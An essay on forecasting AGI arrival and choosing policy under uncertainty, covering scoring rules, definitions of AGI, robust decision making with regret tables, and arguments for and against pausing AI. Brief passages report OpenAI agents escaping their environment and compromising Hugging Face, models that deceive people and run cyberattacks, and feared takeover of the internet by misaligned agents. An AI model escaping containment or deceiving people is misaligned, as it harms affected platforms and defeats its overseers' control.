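Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument concerns track records for rare events. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%, that one would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet by their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier rule, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of a range.

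This is a serious problem for extinction forecasts. If a catastrophe would do a million units of damage, a 1% chance of it justifies spending up to 10,000 units on prevention, while a one-in-a-million chance justifies spending only 1 unit. A government could not use scoring records to decide which forecaster to trust.

The argument is much weaker against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who gives probabilities between 3% and 80% isn't dealing with one-in-a-million events, and a few dozen questions can reveal that someone says 80% when 3% would be right. AGI also has some reference classes, although people dispute them, and many of the steps towards it are measurable. The demand for a justification still applies, so a ministry that acts on "80% by 2030" should be able to explain which definition and model produced the figure.

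Critics of this position reply that calling a question incalculable is a claim that needs evidence. Someone might mean only that the arguments so far are too weak to change their estimate, which is reasonable but presupposes an estimate. Or they might demonstrate a specific limit. Meteorologists can do this for the weather, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until, after a couple of weeks, a daily forecast is little better than the seasonal average. Nobody has demonstrated a comparable limit for AGI. Saying that there are too many possibilities doesn't establish one, because elections and wars also have too many possibilities to list, and forecasters still beat chance on those.

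Doing nothing isn't neutral here, just as it isn't with AGI dates, because a government that leaves AI alone also imposes risks on people and owes them a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against basing a costly policy on a single extinction estimate, but it doesn't rule out using a range of AGI dates to find out which policies depend on the date.

### Does AGI exist in 2026?

Some of the disagreement about AGI is about what the word means, and probability represents that kind of disagreement poorly. Philosophers have a method for statements with vague terms, called supervaluation, in which they evaluate the statement under every reasonable way of making the term precise. The statement is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. More facts about the world would not settle an indeterminate statement.

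"A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people is AGI" is true on every definition in this debate. "AGI exists in 2026" is true on the loosest definitions, which ChatGPT had met by 2023, and false on HLMI, which includes physical work. For several definitions in between, nobody has run the necessary tests on GPT-6 Astra. Those tests can't change the overall verdict, because whatever the results, the statement would still be true on the loosest definitions and false on HLMI.

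The verdict depends on which definitions count as reasonable. Someone might exclude the loosest because chatbots met them years ago, and the strictest because intelligence doesn't require physical skills such as bricklaying. Whether the statement is true would then depend on the definitions in between, and the missing tests would matter a great deal. OpenAI's claim in September that the AGI era had begun would then be a factual claim that still needed evidence.

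We can use the same method to explain where the 3–80% range comes from. In that example, any system that meets a stricter definition of AGI also meets the looser ones. There is therefore a 3% chance that AGI will exist on every definition at the end of 2030, a 20% chance that it will exist on none, and a 77% chance that it will exist on some but not others. On these invented figures, people will most likely still disagree in 2030 about whether AGI has arrived, because the answer will depend on which definition they use.

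Supervaluation also explains why people keep asking for the date of AGI's arrival. Once AI has met every definition, "AGI arrived on some particular day" will be true on all of them, since each definition has a first day on which some system met it. But that day will differ between definitions, so no claim that AGI arrived on a specific date will be true on all of them.

### Choosing a representation

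A single distribution suits anyone who has to commit to a number. Tournament forecasters need one because nobody can score a range properly, and insurers need one because they have to quote a price. The distribution should use one written definition of AGI, so that events can prove it wrong.

A range of probabilities suits an adviser to people who disagree about models or definitions. The adviser should first work out the break-even probability. If the whole range is on one side of it, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the break-even point falls inside the range, the adviser should report which assumptions put the probability above it and which put it below. Reporting the midpoint instead would hide the fact that the decision depends on those assumptions.

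Scenarios are better than probabilities when planners don't yet know what could go wrong, since putting a probability on a loss nobody has described is of little use. Planners can add probabilities later to the few events that turn out to matter.

When people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, the best answer is to list the definitions and judge whether current systems meet each one. A journalist who asks an AI company for its "probability that this is AGI" will get a number that depends on both what the model can do and how the company defines AGI.

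## Choosing what to do when the date is unknown

A ministry that cannot get an agreed date for AGI can still assess how each of its plans would turn out if AGI came early or late. Sometimes one plan does tolerably well either way, and the argument about the date then matters much less.

### Robust decision making

Planners usually predict first, then choose a plan to suit the prediction. Robust decision making, which RAND researchers have developed since the 1990s, starts with the plan. Analysts work out how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) warns that predicting first can lead to gridlock, because people argue about the projections, or to overconfidence in a plan that only suits the expected future.

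They describe a water agency in Southern California that had adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND helped it to reconsider:

1. List the plans, goals and uncertainties. The agency decided that a plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.
2. Run the plans across many futures. RAND tested the 2005 plan in 200 futures with different climates, import costs and success at recycling water. It failed in about 120.
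3. Find where each plan fails. Costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced imports more than expected.
4. Revise the plan and test it again. In the new version, the agency would check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and would act if it had. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to expand recycling and store more water from wet years, which brought them down to 25.

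Nobody knew how likely each of the 200 futures was, so failing in 120 of them does not mean a 60% chance of failure. The agency didn't need those probabilities to win support for the new plan. Even customers who doubted climate change supported it, since they could agree on the plan without agreeing on a forecast.

The method can also expose an assumption that decides the answer. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money because they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about Congress. A plan for AGI could depend just as heavily on assumptions about what governments will do after a serious accident.

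*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies. It argues that these policies are good at controlling what one company deploys but adapt poorly to changes outside it. AI changes much faster than groundwater, so a ministry would have to check far more often than every five years.

### Three policies and their regrets

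Here is a small invented example with only two futures. AGI arrives either early, by the end of 2030, or late. Early arrival would do 200 units of damage to an unprepared country, while late arrival would leave time to prepare at leisure. The ministry has three options:

- Prepare now. This costs 40 and reduces the damage from early arrival to 20.
- Wait. This costs nothing now.
- Prepare in stages. The ministry spends 10 on monitoring and outline plans, and another 40 if AI passes certain tests, which serve as triggers. The second stage is rushed, so early arrival still does 30 of damage.

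The regret of a policy is how much more it costs than the best policy for the future that actually happens:

| Policy | Total cost if early | Total cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 200 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Prepare in stages | 80 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

A ministry that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will prepare in stages. If it followed the worst-case rule from the previous section, it would prepare now, because that option's worst cost, 60, is the lowest of the three.

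Several numbers could reverse the choice of stages:

- The chance of early arrival. If the ministry cares about average cost, waiting is cheapest when that chance is below about 8%, and preparing now is cheapest when it is above 60%.
- The damage. If early arrival would do less than 80 of damage to an unprepared country, waiting has the smallest largest regret.
- The value of preparations if AGI comes late. If more than half of the 40 pays for itself in other ways, for example because the new experts also improve ordinary computer security, preparing now has the smallest largest regret.

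Doubt can move a forecaster's estimate of the first of these numbers in either direction. If it raises the estimate from 1% to 10%, the cheapest policy on average changes from waiting to preparing in stages. If it lowers the estimate from 70% to 40%, preparing in stages is again the cheapest, but it replaces preparing now, so the forecaster takes less precaution than before. In this example, caution in belief about the date favours a flexible plan, but not always a more cautious one.

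When the ministry minimizes regret, adding an option it would never choose can change its decision. Suppose it could also run a permanent emergency programme that prevents all the damage. The programme would cost 35 if AGI came early and 150 if it had to run for decades. Its largest regret is 150, so the ministry would reject it. But including it lowers the best possible cost of early arrival from 60 to 35, which raises the largest regret of preparing in stages to 45. The largest regret of preparing now stays at 40, so the ministry would choose that instead. Comparing average costs avoids this problem but requires a probability of early arrival.

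The figures in the table also hold only if the triggers always work. If AGI arrives early and the triggers fail, the staged policy has a loss of 210, even worse than waiting. At a 20% chance of early arrival, staging still has the lowest average loss of the three policies if the triggers work more than 38% of the time. At a 50% chance, they have to work more than 92% of the time.

This is the weakness that the third step of robust decision making should find, and the fourth step is to revise the plan. Some preparations, such as passing laws and training evaluators, take years however urgent they become. The ministry could spend 25 on this slow work now and another 25 when the triggers are met. Suppose early arrival then does 20 of damage if the triggers work and 70 if they fail. These are the regrets:

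| Policy | Early, triggers work | Early, triggers fail | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 140 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Prepare in stages | 20 | 150 | 10 | 150 |
| Start the slow work now | 10 | 35 | 25 | 35 |

The revised policy has the smallest maximum regret. However, if early arrival has a 20% chance and the triggers work 80% of the time, its average loss is about 6 higher than that of the original staged policy.

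### Costs of error, triggers and indicators

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because it is worse to be underprepared than overprepared. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument. Evaluators and monitoring systems would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050, whereas if it arrived in the early 2030s, a government without them could face dangerous systems with no safeguards. But they point out that premature rules can favour large companies over startups and hold back defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the inventions such rules prevent. The argument can also justify almost any amount of spending, because there is always a worse catastrophe to point to.

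They advise governments to begin with investments that are worth having whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do in tests before companies release it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They should continue to support research regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, but governments need to build the unemployment insurance and retraining systems beforehand, because that takes years.

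The RAND review suggests monitoring five things: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the share of AI research that AI does, productivity, the cost of training runs, and abilities that matter for national security. It recommends explicit triggers, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and a series of benchmarks, but no single milestone has changed policy much.

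These two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open. But if the review takes a year and AGI arrives in the meantime, the trigger has failed. The ministry could reduce this risk by settling in advance who will decide, by what deadline, and what will happen if they miss it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI then paused parts of its development of advanced models. This shows that a company can act quickly on a warning, although OpenAI acted only after the harm. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another such warning. In July, staff at several leading AI companies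 proposed a more gradual approach, starting with the slow work of building the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They called on Washington to support an international effort to build these tools, but did not yet ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026).

### A portfolio for early and late dates

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought warns officials against two mistakes. The first is to hear that the date is uncertain and pick whichever plausible date they like. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. The uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be left.

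Ord recommends a portfolio, in which different people prepare for different dates. It should favour early dates somewhat more than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for them. Ord thinks governments and academics give early dates too little weight, while people who already work on AI risk may give them too much and neglect projects that take longer.

Plans for a late AGI date also need to account for changes in the world. By 2035 the leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, unemployment may be above 10%, and export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. A plan that depends on today's companies and politicians could be useless by then.

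Founding a research field or writing a book takes years to have an effect, but Ord thinks people give up on such projects too easily. A book needs about five years, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, that risk lowers the book's expected value by 20%. The book is still the better choice if, without early arrival, it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much as the best quick project. Someone who gave early arrival an 80% chance would need the book to be worth more than five times as much. Ord also acknowledges that quick projects have an advantage, because few people work on AI safety now and more will later, so each person's work counts for more today.

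### From high stakes to caution

The ministry in the example faced a limited loss. People who call for a pause in AI development fear the death of everyone, or a permanent loss of human control. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, tries to argue for concern from premises that are hard to reject:

1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.
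2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even if progress is slow, people could gradually lose power to AI.
3. Credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment call for urgent research and precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

Doubt does support action in Chappell's argument, because someone has to be very sure that superintelligence is far off to reject the first premise. Even a small chance of catastrophe matters when so many lives are at stake. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade and would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone, the overall chance is one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths. But Chappell's conclusion leaves open which precautions to take, so someone could accept it, fund more safety research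 and still oppose a pause.

A commenter rejects the first premise, arguing that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence and that current AI is the wrong kind of technology. Chappell replies that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive during a period of surprising progress than in an average decade. The commenter also says that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

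Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this last point used to be right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He argues that researchers can learn more from today's models, which can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

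The AI Futures Project wants to go further. In November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The urgency of this call depends on a fairly confident forecast, whereas Chappell's argument needs only a small chance of early arrival. But the group already wanted a slowdown, so the new date only made its call more urgent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

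In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay AI that can replace AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout.

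By these estimates, the waiting period would provide much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The estimates are rough, because they come from the AI Futures model, which had badly underestimated the pace of progress three months earlier. Lifland would pause first and negotiate with China, resuming only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without letting China win.

### Objections to slowing down

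Delaying AGI would mean going without its benefits for longer. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people who want the abundance AI could bring have to avoid its risks first. The strength of this reply depends on how much a delay would reduce those risks. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. For someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a smaller reduction. People who think a delay would let a more reckless developer take the lead might expect no reduction.

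A second objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If we must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, we can't build AI, because it might kill people, and we can't delay it, because people might die of diseases it would have cured. This is a good objection to anyone who looks at only one of these risks, but not to people who compare them. Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle, that it can make sense to guard against the worst outcome when nobody can estimate the probability of a potential catastrophe.

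Robust decision making offers another way to make precaution usable. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a town that wants to release pollution into a lake without crossing an unknown threshold that could permanently ruin it. They compared three versions of robustness: giving up some expected benefit to depend less on assumptions, performing acceptably across many possible futures, and keeping options open. All three favoured similar strategies, which kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults.

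Critics also worry that a pause would be hard to reverse. The forum user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter. They also argue that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a pause lasting extremely long, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares people with this worry to a burning person who won't let anyone put out the fire in case they never get warm again.

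Grace is probably right that a pause wouldn't be permanent, since investors came back after earlier AI winters. But a pause of several decades is easier to imagine, especially if the companies that benefit from the rules lobby to keep them. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. That follows if AI is as dangerous as she thinks, but people who doubt the danger have no reason to agree.

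Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to basing policy on extinction forecasts, propose an alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could build it by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone.

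Some RAND researchers also put resilience first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open, without trying to restrict the pace. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

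The best reply is that resilience only works against harms that leave someone able to recover. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A resilient society could recover from that but not from extinction, so people who think extinction is likely have good reason to want prevention as well. They can still support most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since these would help whichever side is right.

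### Probabilities and values

Each of these disputes includes a question that evidence could help to answer and one that it could not:

| Dispute | About probabilities | About values |
|---|---|---|
| Is a 1% chance enough to act on? | Is the chance really that high? | Should small chances of enormous losses drive policy? |
| Should we delay the benefits? | How much would a year's delay reduce the risk? | How much do future generations count? |
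| Could a pause last too long? | How likely is development to restart? | How bad would a future without superintelligence be? |
| What if China doesn't stop? | Would China agree, and would it keep its word? | How much worse would it be if China built superintelligence first? |
| Resilience or restriction? | Could society recover from the worst accidents? | Who has to prove their case, the regulator or the developer? |

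Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about probabilities. Both want the benefits of AI, fear losing control of it and don't want China to win. But Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China. Evidence about how quickly alignment research is progressing could bring them closer together. Such evidence would do less to settle wolajacy's disagreement with someone who would be content to live without superintelligence.

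### Reporting a forecast to a decision maker

A decision maker needs to know what event the forecast covers, the range of probabilities, the assumptions, what would change the forecast, and when the forecaster will review it. Sarma and colleagues add that the forecast should connect to a choice. A minister who knows only that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance or be worth its cost. The forecaster should therefore say how the forecast changes under each policy and where the break-even points are.

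A single year is a poor summary of an uncertain forecast. Ord expects many people to treat *AI 2027* as discredited if 2027 passes without transformative AI. It is better to tell a minister in plain words how wide the range is, for example that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

Lifland's group followed much of this advice in November. It defined each event, gave a range for the automation of white-collar work, named its main source, and assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Because of that assumption, if governments respond by pausing development and 2027 passes without major events, that will not show that the forecast was wrong.

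Here is a model statement for the ministry in the example, with invented probabilities:

We give a 10–30% chance that by the end of 2030, a commercially available AI system will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An independent panel will decide by majority vote whether this has happened. The low figure comes from the history of comparable inventions and the high figure from recent trends in AI. We assume that investment continues, that no war cuts off the supply of advanced chips, and that no government halts development. At any probability in this range, preparing in stages gives the lowest expected loss if the triggers work at least four times in five. If that reliability is in doubt, we favor starting the slow work now. We would raise the range if AI completed most of a leading company's research projects without help, and lower it if progress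 on such projects stalled for a year. We will review this forecast on June 1, 2027, or within two weeks of either event.
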